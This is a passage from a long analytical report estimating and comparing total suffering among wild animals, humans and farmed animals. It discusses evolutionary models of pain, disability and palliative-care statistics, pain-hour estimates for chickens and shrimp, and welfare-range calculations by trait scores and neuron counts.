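In 1995, Yew-Kwang Ng tried to avoid these guesses by working out how much suffering natural selection should produce. His model divides each species into animals that succeed in breeding, which feel enjoyment *E*, and animals that fail, which feel suffering *S*. There are *n* failures for every success.

Ng assumed that feelings have a cost, such as energy or distraction, which he called *C*. He made two assumptions about it. Enjoyment and suffering cost the same to produce, and each extra unit of cost buys less feeling than the last. Economists call a curve of that shape concave. Selection then makes the difference between success and failure as large as it can on a fixed budget:

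maximise *E*(*C*ₑ) + *S*(*C*ₛ), where *C*ₑ + *nC*ₛ is fixed

Making failure more painful costs *n* times as much as making success more pleasant, because there are *n* times as many failures. At the best division of the budget, the extra suffering from one more unit spent on each failure is *n* times the extra enjoyment from one more unit spent on the success:

*S*′(*C*ₛ) = *n* × *E*′(*C*ₑ)

A failing animal therefore suffers less than a successful one enjoys, and the more failures there are, the less each one suffers. Ng recognised this, but he argued from a diagram that the large number of failures always more than makes up for their weaker suffering, so that *nS* is greater than *E*. He called this result the Buddhist Premise.

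Groff and Ng found that the diagram was misleading. In their counterexample, feeling grows as *C*^(3/4), which meets both of Ng's assumptions but makes *E* equal to *n*³*S*, so total enjoyment exceeds total suffering. The outcome depends on how sharply the curve flattens, as three cases with 1,000 failures per success show.

| Feeling grows as | Suffering of one failure, relative to the enjoyment of one success | Total suffering ÷ total enjoyment |
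|---|---|---|
| *C*^(1/4) | One tenth | 100 |
| *C*^(1/2) | One thousandth | 1 |
| *C*^(3/4) | One billionth | One millionth |

To find the general condition for total suffering to exceed total enjoyment, Groff and Ng rearranged the equation above to give *n* = *S*′ ÷ *E*′ and substituted it into *nS* > *E*, which becomes *S* × *S*′ > *E* × *E*′. Each side is half the slope of the squared curve, so suffering is greater if the squared curve is steeper at *C*ₛ than at *C*ₑ. Since *C*ₛ is the smaller cost, this is certain if the squared curve is concave. That is a stronger condition than Ng's, and nobody knows whether real nervous systems meet it.

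Groff and Ng think a logarithmic curve may be the most plausible, because perception often works that way. People can tell a 10-centimetre line from an 11-centimetre one as easily as a 100-centimetre line from a 110-centimetre one. In this version, the intensity of a feeling is ln(α*C* + 1), where *C* is its cost and α sets how strong a feeling a given cost produces. The balance between enjoyment and suffering can then go either way, and a higher average cost per animal, *M*, shifts it towards suffering. If a higher *M* means more intense feelings, animals that feel more strongly would have a worse balance.

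For species with very many young, the logarithmic version gives an almost all-or-nothing answer. With 1,000 failures per success, suffering exceeds enjoyment once α*M* rises above about 1.01. Below about 1, the arrangement that uses the fewest resources involves no suffering, so the doomed young feel none. The result that enjoyment exceeds suffering therefore depends on larvae hardly suffering, which the model was supposed to help determine.

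The model also ties feelings to success and failure in breeding, but most pleasures and pains come from events such as eating or injury. Browning and Veit point out that an animal that dies young may have eaten well and rested comfortably many times. Successful animals can also have hard lives. *Natural and artificial selection and suffering and well-being* notes that the fittest may have to work harder than others to feed their young.

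Tomasik never gave the 1995 proof much weight. He told Groff in an online exchange that friends he discussed it with in 2006 found it too speculative and biologically unrealistic. Groff agreed that such arguments deserve little weight, and stressed that suffering may well predominate in nature even though the model doesn't show it. The correction removes one reason to believe that suffering predominates and adds only a weak reason to doubt it.

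### Should animals that usually die young feel less pain?

The weak reason has become popular anyway. It holds that when a painful event is almost unavoidable, intense pain wastes resources, so selection should reduce it. A related argument compares what animals stand to gain and lose. A human who loses a limb loses far more than a good meal could provide, so it makes sense for the loss to hurt badly. For an animal with a one in 50,000 chance of breeding, a single good meal may be worth the risk of losing a limb. Such an animal might evolve strong pleasure in success and only mild pain in injury, and people who imagine themselves in its place would misjudge its life.

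Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, accepts that this may be true of adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and have little use for healthy legs. Most baby sea turtles also die early, but the survivors live for 50 to 80 years and need to learn to protect their limbs. The hatchlings that birds eat have the same nervous system as these survivors. An animal's odds of dying soon are therefore weak evidence of how much it would gain from feeling pain if it lived, which is what matters.

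Hunger poses another problem for the argument. Pain after an injury teaches an animal something, but hunger has to last until the animal eats, because an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. Finding food is one of the few things that affect which fish larvae survive, so if larvae feel hunger at all, there is no good reason to expect it to be faint.

Gloor adds that some suffering serves no purpose and persists because preventing it would reduce an animal's fitness more than the suffering does. A host can't groom away an internal parasite, and the parasite often benefits from keeping the host alive. Old animals get arthritis after they finish breeding, when selection has little effect. Lasting bliss is much less likely to persist by accident, since a blissful animal would stop doing what it needs to survive.

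Adelstein objects that whatever makes pain wasteful in short-lived animals should make pleasure wasteful too. This objection works against the view that short lives contain less feeling of both kinds, but not against the argument about gains and losses, which predicts weak pain and strong pleasure. On balance, the evolutionary arguments give some reason to lower estimates of pain from injury in very short-lived animals, but much less reason to lower estimates of suffering from hunger, illness or cold.

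### Is the average wild life good or bad?

The belief that wild animals are generally happy is older than the debate about r-selection. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin consoled readers that in nature "death is generally prompt", and in his autobiography he judged that "happiness decidedly prevails". He reasoned that if the members of a species habitually suffered to an extreme degree, they would neglect to breed. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, went further in *Darwinism* (1889), calling the suffering caused by the struggle for existence "altogether insignificant". He thought that educated people were projecting their own feelings onto animals.

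Darwin's argument is good for animals that live long enough to breed, but it doesn't cover the 99,998 young that die before then, because their misery, however great, cannot reduce the number of offspring they leave.

Browning and Veit have revived the happier picture in more detail. An animal that dislikes the cold can also enjoy curling up in a warm den. Young animals play, and birds seem to get opioid rewards from singing. Being alive may itself feel mildly good, since an animal that enjoys existing has a reason to keep itself alive. The critic who compared a tadpole's million seconds of swimming and growing with its few seconds of dying made a similar point.

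One reply to the tadpole example is an analogy with imaginary aliens who evolved where oxygen was scarce and feel happy whenever they find some. They would be wrong to conclude that humans, surrounded by oxygen, must always be happy. Similarly, a tadpole in warm water full of food may feel neutral.

Tomasik and Adelstein argue from the pain of dying instead. Tomasik would give up several years of life to avoid the average death in the wild, so he thinks most animals suffer more than they enjoy, except perhaps those that live more than about three years. Adelstein says he wouldn't accept an extra week of life if it ended with ten minutes of being boiled alive.

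In *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, Plant responds to Tomasik using Tomasik's own example of a zebra that takes six minutes to die. For its death to outweigh the good in a 25-year life, each minute of dying would have to be about 2.2 million times as bad as an average minute of its life was good, or about 1.5 million times counting only waking hours. Plant also accuses Tomasik of a bait and switch for describing the horrible deaths of large mammals and then applying the conclusion to insects because they are numerous.

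Plant's calculation works for any animal. The break-even value is the time the animal lives before it starts dying divided by the time it spends dying. Dying outweighs the rest of the animal's life if, minute for minute, it is more than that many times as bad as the rest was good.

| Life | Time spent dying | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra, 25 years | 6 minutes | 2.2 million |
| Tadpole, two weeks | 10 seconds | 120,000 |
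| Plant's second example, 1.15 years | 1 hour | 10,000 |
| Small animal, one week | 10 minutes | 1,000 |
| Fish larva, three days | 1 day | 2 |

The result depends on how much worse extreme pain is than ordinary life is good. In a 2026 debate about insects on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant had equated a second of excruciating pain with 24 hours of healthy life, a ratio of 86,400. Another said he would accept ten minutes of such pain in return for 24 healthy hours, a ratio of 144. At the higher ratio, the pain of dying outweighs the good of the life before it in the last three rows of the table, but at the lower ratio it does so only for the fish larva. Starvation is probably not excruciating throughout, but it would only have to be a little over twice as bad as the larva's earlier days were good to outweigh them.

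So Plant is convincing about zebras, but Adelstein has a much stronger case about fish larvae, if they are conscious and starve slowly. Plant's other objection, that predators enjoy their meals, also matters less for small animals. Several lions share one zebra, but one small fish swallows many larvae, so each larva's death brings very little pleasure.

The participant with the lower ratio argued that pain depends on what an animal is used to. He said that goalkeepers and boxers make light of heavy blows to the face, so desk-bound academics are poor judges of how much wild animals suffer. But a larva that starves to death has not had years to get used to starving, as a boxer has with being hit. The participant also thought that male mantises must have a natural optimism, because they approach females despite the danger.

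The participant with the higher ratio nevertheless put the chance that a wild invertebrate has a good life at about 50%. He thought research should narrow this uncertainty before anyone tries to change the number of wild invertebrates. His opponent answered that the question is a matter of belief until someone solves the problem of consciousness, and preferred to rely on the fact that insects try to stay alive. That is weak evidence of happiness, because selection would favour a drive to survive even in an animal whose life was mostly pain. Tomasik adds that most animals probably don't understand death well enough to choose it.

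The dispute is also about values. Tomasik believes that no amount of pleasure in other animals can make up for unbearable suffering, so it will always be obvious to him that suffering dominates in nature. Someone who accepts his view of the facts but thinks pleasures and pains can cancel out could disagree. Plant doubts that better evidence would settle the dispute. Two people who disagree about which of two jugs holds more water can weigh them, but he sees no comparable way to check how a zebra's good and bad moments add up.

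### What researchers have measured

Researchers know more about the causes of stress in wild animals than about how the animals feel. In a study by El Hage and colleagues, which Tomasik cites, mice exposed to a cat for five minutes still did worse on tests of learning and memory 16 to 28 days later. Wild elk living near wolves are constantly on guard, and prey animals in many places breed less and feed elsewhere when predators are nearby.

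Browning and Veit question this evidence because the laboratory animals couldn't escape, whereas wild ones usually can. They add that an elk that keeps looking up may be cautious without being afraid, like a driver checking the mirrors. They also think constant stress is unlikely to evolve because it weakens the immune system. Gloor considers prey animals' background anxiety real and important, since its purpose is to keep them vigilant. Both sides agree that predators change how prey behave, but nobody has yet measured how much of that vigilance is unpleasant.

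Parasites and disease raise the same problem. Counting the worms in a fish is straightforward, but the count doesn't show how ill the fish feels. Researchers have studied visible damage mostly in captive animals, but Eckerström Liedholm (2026), in *Welfare implications of injuries and deformities in wild fish*, proposes using it as a field measure of welfare in wild ones. Injuries and deformities often result from parasites, fights and failed attacks, and observers can score them without disturbing the animal. Wild Animal Initiative's *Wild fish welfare* (2026) describes knowledge of wild fish welfare as still very limited.

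This method would also miss the most common victims, because surveys of living fish mostly record survivors. A larva that starves on its fourth day may have no injury, and a predator that catches its prey leaves nothing to score.

Comparing pleasure with pain is harder still. *Can positive welfare counterbalance negative and can net welfare be assessed* (2023) recommends combining observations of behaviour with physical measures, such as levels of the hormone oxytocin, and experiments on how hard an animal will work for something. These methods suit animals that researchers can watch and test repeatedly, but estimates of the balance of pleasure and pain in wild insects and larvae remain guesswork.

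### Total suffering when most lives are good

A ranking by total suffering doesn't require wild lives to contain more suffering than pleasure, so only some of the optimists' arguments affect it. If larvae die quickly, are numb with shock or are barely conscious, there is less suffering to count. Enjoying warmth, play and food makes animals' lives better, but it doesn't reduce total suffering unless it also shortens or dulls their pain.

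Browning and Veit's figures for cod put happiness well ahead of suffering, but they still include 200,000 seconds of extreme suffering for every 32 years of adult life. That is about an hour and three-quarters of extreme suffering among the larvae each year for every adult cod, not counting any suffering by the adults.

The focus on death can also lead people to underestimate suffering in longer-lived animals. An animal might live for a year, be hungry a fifth of the time, and enjoy the rest. If it finds hunger a hundredth as bad as the worst pain, its hunger adds up to the equivalent of about 17.5 hours of that pain. That is about a hundred times as much suffering as a ten-minute death at full intensity. For larvae, dying may contribute more than hunger, cold and illness, because they have so little life apart from it.

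Estimating the suffering of a whole group therefore requires knowing what share of their conscious time the animals spend suffering and how bad that suffering is, as well as how many are alive. For dying fish larvae alone, the time estimates in the table above range from four hours to 507 days per adult, a factor of about 3,000.

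## Measuring human and farmed-animal suffering

As with wild animals, the two questions that matter for people and livestock are how much of the time they suffer and how badly. The evidence is much better than it is for wild animals, because people can say how they feel and researchers can examine farmed animals at any time. But most of the well-known figures only measure something close to suffering.

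### Years lost to ill health

The Global Burden of Disease study, run from the University of Washington, estimates how much health people lose to 375 diseases and injuries. For each condition, the researchers multiply the number of people who have it by a disability weight, which runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (a loss equal to death), to get the number of years lived with disability. If a million people spend a year with back pain that has a weight of 0.1, they account for 100,000 years lived with disability.

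The latest round, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), puts the world total for 2023 at 990 million years, with a range of 756 million to 1.28 billion. That is about an eighth of a year per person. Low back pain accounts for the most (70 million), followed by depressive disorders (56 million) and anxiety disorders (55 million).

The study's headline figure is larger, at 2.8 billion disability-adjusted life years, but 1.81 billion of those are years that people lost by dying early. Those years matter a great deal, but nobody suffers through them, so a ranking by total suffering should leave them out. Doing so removes most of the burden of some diseases. Malaria, for example, accounted for 52 million disability-adjusted life years in 2023. At least four-fifths of those were lost to early death, because malaria isn't among the 25 leading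 causes of disability, the last of which accounts for 10 million years.

Even the 990 million figure does not measure suffering. To set the weights, researchers described two imaginary people to members of the public and asked which one was healthier. Burstein and colleagues (2015) explain that the weights capture how much a condition limits what a person can do, not how much welfare they lose. So hearing loss counts for as much as all injuries from falls (53 million years each), and iron deficiency counts for more than twice as much as schizophrenia. In the 2013 weights, the final stage of a fatal illness scores 0.54 with pain relief and 0.57 without it, a difference that probably understates how much worse it is to die in pain.

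The scale also stops at 1, the value for death, so it can't represent anything worse. It covers only illness and injury, so it leaves out loneliness, ordinary grief, hunger that hasn't yet become malnutrition, and the fear of people living under bombardment.

*Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap and contributing diseases* (Hay, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weights to calculate that the average person loses 10.7 years, or 14.5% of life, to poor health. These years are weighted by severity, so the figure does not mean a decade of misery. Fifty years with a condition that has a weight of 0.1 would contribute five years to the total. This loss is largest in rich countries, mainly because people there live longer.

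### Counting the seriously ill

A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* tried to measure suffering more directly, to find out how many people need palliative care. It defined serious health-related suffering as pain and severe distress that come with a life-threatening or life-limiting condition and that only medical care can relieve. According to *Global Assessment of Palliative Care Need* (Kwete, Bhadelia and colleagues, 2024), the commission counted 61 million people with such suffering in 2015. Of these, 25.5 million died that year, accounting for 45% of all deaths. Together the 61 million had at least 6 billion days with symptoms.

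The newest count, by Knaul, Arreola-Ornelas and colleagues in *The evolution of serious health-related suffering from 1990 to 2021*, is almost 73.5 million people in 2021, up 74% since 1990. Four-fifths of them live in low- and middle-income countries. Nobody has updated the number of days with symptoms since 2015, for lack of money. At the 2015 average of about 98 days each, the total would be 7.2 billion days, so some 20 million people, or one in 400, would have these symptoms at any moment.

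The estimates of days are the weakest part of the calculation. The commission asked palliative care specialists to picture a typical patient with each disease and estimate how common each symptom was and how long it lasted. The specialists could overrule published findings that differed from their own experience. A separate survey asked 18 experts in poorer countries how many days of care each kind of patient needs. About five of them (27%) replied in the second round.

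This measure tracks suffering much more closely than disability weights do, but it covers much less of it. Depression isn't on the commission's list of conditions, and neither are childbirth, kidney stones or migraine, since they seldom threaten life. It also counts days without grading their severity, so a day of mild breathlessness can count the same as a day of untreated bone cancer pain.

### Asking people how they feel

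Surveys of life satisfaction use people's own ratings instead of expert guesses. Gallup, a polling company, asks people around the world to imagine a ladder on which 0 is the worst possible life for them and 10 is the best, and to say where they stand. The world average is a little above 5. These scores are useful for comparing countries, but they don't measure how much people suffer. Someone in pain every day may still report a high score, because the answer depends on income, family and expectations. The ladder also has no neutral point, so it is unclear whether a 4 is a bad life or a good one that could be better.

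Gallup's questions about the previous day are more helpful. In recent years, about a third of adults have reported physical pain during much of that day, and about four in ten have reported a lot of worry. These answers suggest that moderate pain is far more common than the commission's count implies. The polls leave out children, and they provide little information about the worst cases, partly because people in agony seldom answer pollsters.

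Research on extreme pain relies on reports from people who have had it. Burish and colleagues (2021) asked 1,604 people with cluster headache, which causes repeated attacks of pain around one eye, to rate it alongside other pains they had experienced. The average rating was 9.7 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for labour, 7.0 for pancreatitis and 6.9 for kidney stones. Everyone in the sample had cluster headaches, so the survey can't show how other people would use the scale. Pain rated 9.7 may also be much more than a third worse than pain rated 7.2, because the steps on a pain scale need not be equal. If they are very unequal, a small number of people with the worst pains could account for a large share of human suffering, which the figures above would not reflect.

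For a ranking, 990 million years is a reasonable starting figure if treated as a rough stand-in. A better measure would add up the hours people spend at each level of pain and distress.

### Dread, grief and humiliation

Many people think no animal can suffer as humans do. A cancer patient may spend months dreading a death that takes days, and bereaved parents can grieve for decades. Humiliation requires a sense of how one looks to others. A torture victim may relive the torture for the rest of his life. Depression and anxiety together make up 11% of the world's years lived with disability, so mental suffering is a large part of the human total even on a scale built to measure health.

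Ord replied to this in his 2010 post for the Uehiro Centre, accepting that humans can probably suffer in more ways than other animals but pointing out that extreme pain is among the worst of those ways and that animals share it. That is a good answer about how bad suffering can get, but it does less to address how long suffering lasts. A person can suffer for forty years from a beating that lasted an hour, and few animals live that long, let alone remember what happened to them in that way.

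The difference is one of degree, though. The mice in El Hage's study still showed the effects of meeting a cat weeks later, which is a long time for a mouse. Cows often call for days after farmers take their calves away. The commenter who thought humans have more sentience than all other species combined made exceptions for great apes, and perhaps for whales and dolphins.

There are two limits on how much these human forms of suffering can add. First, Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges already include credit for humans' more varied emotions, so adding a bonus for dread and grief would partly count the same thing twice. Second, eight billion people can't go through more than eight billion person-years of the worst human suffering in a year.

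### Hours of pain on chicken farms

Chickens can't rate their own lives in a survey, so the Welfare Footprint Project, founded by the biologists Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Wladimir Alonso, estimates how long an average animal spends at each of four levels of pain. "Pain" here includes fear, frustration and other kinds of distress.

- Annoying pain is unpleasant, but the animal can ignore it most of the time.
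- Hurtful pain gets in the way of normal behaviour, though the animal can still be distracted from it.
- Disabling pain takes over, so that the animal does little else and enjoys nothing.
- Excruciating pain is unbearable even for a few seconds, as when an animal is scalded alive.

The researchers list the harms that animals meet in a given system and divide each one into phases, such as the first days after a fracture and the weeks of healing. For every phase they estimate its length and the probability that the pain is at each level, using evidence such as behaviour, nerve damage and responses to painkillers. Then, for each level,

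expected hours = share of animals affected × sum over phases of (length × probability of that level)

As an invented example, suppose that half of all hens break a bone, and that the pain has a 70% chance of being disabling in each of the first 48 waking hours and a 10% chance in each of the next 300. The average hen then has 0.5 × (48 × 0.7 + 300 × 0.1) ≈ 32 hours of disabling pain from fractures.

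Most of the project's published results describe what a reform would prevent.

| Reform | Excruciating | Disabling | Hurtful | Annoying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a laying hen from a conventional cage to an indoor aviary | – | 275 hours | 2,313 hours | 4,645 hours |
| Replacing a fast-growing broiler with a slower-growing breed, in better conditions | 25 seconds | 33 hours | 79 hours | – |

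Much of a caged hen's pain comes from wanting to nest, forage and dust-bathe but being unable to. The three figures add up to over 7,200 hours, about as long as she is awake in her whole laying life. The total is this high because the method counts each harm separately, and the hours can overlap. The figures also cover only the difference between cages and aviaries, and hens in aviaries still break their keel bones.

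For broilers, the project also gives the reductions as percentages: 78% for excruciating pain, 66% for disabling pain and 24% for hurtful pain. Dividing the hours prevented by these percentages implies that a conventional broiler spends about 32 seconds in excruciating pain, 50 hours in disabling pain and 330 hours in hurtful pain over its six-week life. Lameness is one of the main causes of this pain. The estimate for hurtful pain is uncertain, with a range from 260 hours prevented to 99 hours added. Slower-growing birds live about two weeks longer, so they have more time to be in pain.

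The calculations behind these estimates are laid out, so a critic can change one number and see how the result changes. But every phase involves judgement, and an outsider can't easily check whether a lame bird's pain is hurtful or disabling. The method also doesn't set how many hours of pain at one level equal an hour at another. The two participants in the insect debate used such different rates for excruciating pain that a broiler's worst 32 seconds cancel out 32 days of healthy life at one rate and about 77 minutes at the other. And "disabling" describes the pain's effect on a chicken, so comparing it with a person's disabling pain still requires a welfare range.

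### Farmed fish and shrimp

There is much less evidence about farmed fish, and much of it concerns slaughter. Schuck-Paim and her colleagues (2025) studied rainbow trout killed by suffocation in air, a common method. They estimated that each trout suffers about ten minutes of pain rated "hurtful" or worse (range roughly two to 22 minutes). Farmed trout live for about a year before slaughter, and crowding, handling, disease and poor water may cause them much longer suffering in that time. In Norway, the largest producer of farmed salmon, about one in six salmon in sea cages died before slaughter in 2023.

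Rethink Priorities' *Shrimp* estimates that farms kill about 440 billion shrimp a year. The same organisation's *Quantifying and Prioritizing Shrimp Welfare Threats* (2024) applied the pain-level method to farmed shrimp. It converted every level of pain into equivalent hours of disabling pain and estimated an average of 154 hours per shrimp, with a range of 13 to 378. Crowding and bad water contributed more than slaughter did. The range is wide because few people have studied how shrimp respond to these conditions. The estimate also assumes that shrimp are sentient.

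Rethink Priorities also estimates that people kill about 25 trillion wild shrimp a year, some 57 for every farmed one. Shrimp that suffocate in nets lived in the wild but died because of people, so their deaths don't fit well under either wild animal suffering or farmed-animal suffering. The simplest solution is to list fishing separately in the comparison.

### One farmed life and one wild life

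In *The Moral Problem of Predation*, McMahan (2015) contrasts the "lifetime of misery and torment" that factory farming inflicts with the "relatively brief agonies" of animals that predators kill. Moen disagrees about wild animals in general, arguing that many wild mammals and birds, perhaps most, suffer at least as much as captive ones.

McMahan and Moen compare different things. McMahan sets a whole farmed life against a brief death in the wild. He clearly doesn't think that all wild agonies are brief, because later in the same chapter he warns that without predators, plant-eating animals might die slowly and painfully of starvation and disease. Moen instead leaves out the harms that farming causes. He says that captive animals usually have enough food and water, live at a comfortable temperature, meet no predators and seldom take hours to die, and that farmers often put down seriously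 ill cattle. This is broadly true of modern farms, but it covers only the harms that farms prevent. Farms create or worsen the lameness, broken bones and frustration in the Welfare Footprint figures.

Counting hours of pain puts both kinds of life on one scale. The first two rows of the next table come from the chicken figures above. The figures in the other rows are invented, except for the six minutes a lioness takes to suffocate a zebra. They assume sixteen waking hours a day and disabling pain throughout the last illness, hunger or attack.

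| Life | Length | Disabling pain | Per day lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional broiler | 6 weeks | 50 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Caged hen, counting only what an aviary would prevent | About 80 weeks | 275 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Nestling that starves over two days | 10 days | 32 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Adult songbird that is ill for its last ten days | 2 years | 160 hours | 0.2 hours |
| Zebra that a lioness kills | 25 years | 6 minutes | 0.04 seconds |

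McMahan is right about the zebra, unless its earlier life was full of pain. The nestling supports Moen. A wild population contains both kinds of life. If nine nestlings starve for every one that becomes the adult songbird in the table, the ten birds together have 448 hours of disabling pain in 820 days of life. That is about 45 hours per life, almost as much as the broiler, but only about half an hour per day lived, less than half the broiler's rate. The daily figure is multiplied by the number of animals alive at one time, and the figure per life by the number born in a year.

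If predators kill all nine nestlings within seconds, the averages fall to 16 hours per life and 0.2 hours per day. Predators cause most nest failures among songbirds, so this version is probably closer to the truth than the one in which every nestling starves. On these rough numbers, an ordinary day is worse for a broiler than for a wild songbird. The table leaves out any pain that healthy-looking wild birds feel from parasites, cold or hunger. If they are often in serious pain from these causes, the gap would narrow or even reverse.

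Averages for farmed animals also need care when many die young. Hatcheries kill billions of male chicks a year, usually within a day of hatching, because they don't lay eggs. Including them lowers the average pain per farmed chicken but hardly changes the average per day of life.

An account of wild lives as detailed as the one for broilers would settle the disagreement. Biologists would have to tag young animals soon after birth, find out what kills each one, and record how long it was hungry, ill or injured first. In some species, such as Atlantic salmon, or wild boar and pigs, wild and farmed animals can be compared directly. Most wild salmon that go to sea never come back, whereas five in six farmed salmon in Norway survive to slaughter. But we can't tell from survival rates which group is in more pain on an average day, and sea lice infest both.

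Poirier, Bateson and colleagues (2019) proposed estimating how an animal's experiences have added up over its life from changes in its hippocampus, a brain region that long-term stress alters and good conditions can restore. Comparing this region in wild boar and farmed pigs would test whether one group's lives have been harder overall. But breeding has changed pigs' brains, so researchers would first have to find out how much of any difference is inherited.

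Another test would be to offer wild birds at feeders the choice that Danbury's team gave broilers, between plain food and food containing a painkiller, at a dose safe for the species. If ordinary wild birds chose the drugged food as often as lame broilers do, that would be strong evidence for Moen's view. If only visibly injured birds did, McMahan's contrast would look sound for birds that survive long enough to visit a feeder, but the experiment would still miss starving nestlings.

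## Working out and comparing the totals

To compare whole groups, the suffering in a typical life has to be combined with the number of lives. A group's suffering at any moment is the product of four numbers:

total suffering = *N* × *p* × *w* × *s*

*N* is the standing population, *p* is the probability that its members are sentient, and *w* is their welfare range if they are. The severity, *s*, is how bad the average member feels at a random moment, as a share of the worst it could feel. An animal has a severity of 0.1 if it spends a tenth of its life in the worst possible pain and the rest comfortable, or if it spends its whole life at a tenth of that intensity.

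For people, *N* is 8 billion, and *p* and *w* are both 1. If years lived with disability can stand in for suffering, *s* is about 0.12. Hardly any wild animal has a comparable figure, so the simplest start is to give every group the same severity as people and express its total as a multiple of the human total. Severity then cancels out, leaving *N* × *p* × *w* ÷ 8 billion. Anyone who thinks hens suffer twice as severely as people, relative to the worst that each can feel, can double the multiple for hens.

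### Filling in the numbers

The totals depend so heavily on the choice of welfare range that this report calculates them twice. One calculation uses the trait-based mean ranges in Fischer's book, which already include the probability of sentience. Pigs stand in for all mammals, chickens for birds, carp for fish, and black soldier flies for ants and termites. The book has no figure for mites, springtails or nematodes. The 2023 mean for silkworms stands in for mites, springtails and farmed insect larvae, and Fischer's rough estimate for an animal with five simple traits stands in for nematodes.

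The other version makes a sentient animal's range proportional to its number of neurons. *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* (Grilo, 2025) lists counts for most of the groups, including 3 billion for a cow, 10 million for a zebrafish and 250,000 for an ant. Its figures for springtails (6,000) and mites (2,750) are guesses by Gemini, Google's AI model. The resulting ranges must still be multiplied by a probability of sentience. These probabilities come mostly from Duffy's table, but the 0.5% for nematodes is Fischer's.

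| Group | Wild | Farmed | *p* × *w*, trait scores | *p* × *w*, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 8.4 × 10¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁹ | 0.44 | 0.0023 wild, 0.035 farmed |
| Birds | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2.55 × 10¹⁰ | 0.40 | 0.0049 wild, 0.0023 farmed |
| Fish | 10¹⁵ | 10¹¹ | 0.24 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Farmed shrimp | – | 10¹¹ | 0.08 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Farmed insects | – | 10¹¹ | 0.018 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Ants and termites | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | – | 0.073 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
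| Mites and springtails | 9.5 × 10¹⁸ | – | 0.018 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Soil nematodes | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | – | 0.00027 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Fish show how a row works. A zebrafish has 0.000116 times as many neurons as a person, and Duffy gives salmon a 45% chance of being sentient, so the neuron version gives

10¹⁵ × 0.45 × 0.000116 ≈ 5.2 × 10¹⁰

That is about 6.5 times the human total of 8 × 10⁹. The trait version gives 10¹⁵ × 0.24 = 2.4 × 10¹⁴, or 30,000 times the human total.

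Adding up the rows gives four versions of the comparison, each counting more kinds of animal than the one above it. Every figure is a multiple of the human total.

| Animals that count | Farmed, traits | Wild, traits | Farmed, neurons | Wild, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals and birds | 1.5 | 7 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Fish too | 4.5 | 30,000 | 0.03 | 7 |
| Arthropods too | 6 | 23 million | 0.03 | 21 |
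| Nematodes too | 6 | 38 million | 0.03 | 22 |

The wild totals leave out reptiles and amphibians, which are too few compared with fish to change the totals much. They also leave out marine arthropods such as copepods, which would make the bottom two trait figures several times larger.

The neuron column for farmed animals is consistent with other estimates. According to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*, the philosopher William MacAskill calculated that humans outweigh all farmed animals thirty to one by neurons, a farmed-to-human ratio of about 0.03. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2013) put the human share at over 95% when compared with farmed land animals alone. Grilo's summary gives farmed animals "1.87 times as many neurons as humans", but his own table adds up to 1.87%, so quoting the summary would overstate the farmed total a hundredfold.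 His percentage is lower than MacAskill's partly because he leaves out pigs, sheep and goats.

The neuron total for wild fish is less certain. Fabiano (2023), in *Vertebrate neuron counts*, puts the average fish at 19.9 million neurons, twice Grilo's figure, which would raise the total from 6.5 to about 13. Tomasik's range for the number of wild fish starts at 10¹³, which would lower the total to 0.065 using Grilo's neuron count.

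Wild animals have the largest total under both methods if fish are included. The two estimates differ by a factor of several thousand for fish and more than a million for arthropods. Farmed animals come second by trait scores, but by neurons people come second, far ahead of farmed animals.

### Break-even values

Because the inputs are so uncertain, it is often more useful to ask how much an average animal would have to suffer, relative to an average human, for its group's total to match humanity's. That ratio is 8 billion divided by the number of animals in the group.

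| Group | Animals per person | Suffering each needs, relative to an average person |
|---|---|---|
| Land livestock | 4 | 0.27 |
| Wild mammals and birds | 17 | 0.06 |
| Wild fish | 125,000 | 8 millionths |
| Ants and termites | 19 million | 50 billionths |
| All soil arthropods | 1.25 billion | Less than a billionth |
| Soil nematodes | 55 billion | 18 trillionths |

The last column combines the probability of sentience, the welfare range and the severity. If fish have a 10% chance of being sentient, a sentient fish would have to suffer 80 millionths as much as a person for the fish total to match the human total. Adelstein wrote that a 10% chance would be enough for the suffering of fish to dwarf that of humans. With trait scores, the fish total at that probability is thousands of times the human total. With neuron counts, it is only about 1.5 times the human total, so Adelstein's claim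 depends on intensity falling much more slowly than the number of neurons.

Severity matters most for fish, because estimates of how larvae die vary widely. If every larva dies in ten seconds, the most optimistic estimate, and adult fish never suffer, there are about four hours of larval dying per adult per year. Even if dying is as bad as anything a fish can feel, the severity is then about 0.0005, around 0.4% of the human figure of 0.12. By trait scores, fish would still suffer about 120 times as much as humanity. By neurons, humanity would suffer about 40 times as much as fish. So under the neuron method, what larvae experience over a few days can determine whether people or fish have the larger total.

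The human figure of 0.12 is a weak point because it measures lost health rather than suffering. If the true figure on a scale of suffering were 0.03, every animal with its own severity estimate would count four times as much relative to people.

Comparing wild fish with farmed fish avoids most of these problems, because the welfare range is roughly the same for both. There are about 10,000 wild fish for each farmed one. The farmed total is larger only if a farmed fish suffers more than 10,000 times as much per day as a wild one, and no evidence suggests anything close to that.

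### Mammals and birds alone

Among mammals and birds, the comparison between farmed and wild animals is close. Wild ones outnumber livestock by about 4.5 to one, so farmed animals suffer more in total if each suffers more than about 4.5 times as much per day as a wild one. Older livestock counts give a higher threshold. Sittler-Adamczewski's *Consistent Vegetarianism and the Suffering of Wild Animals* uses 24 billion livestock against at least 60 billion land birds and 100 billion land mammals, which gives a threshold of 6.7.

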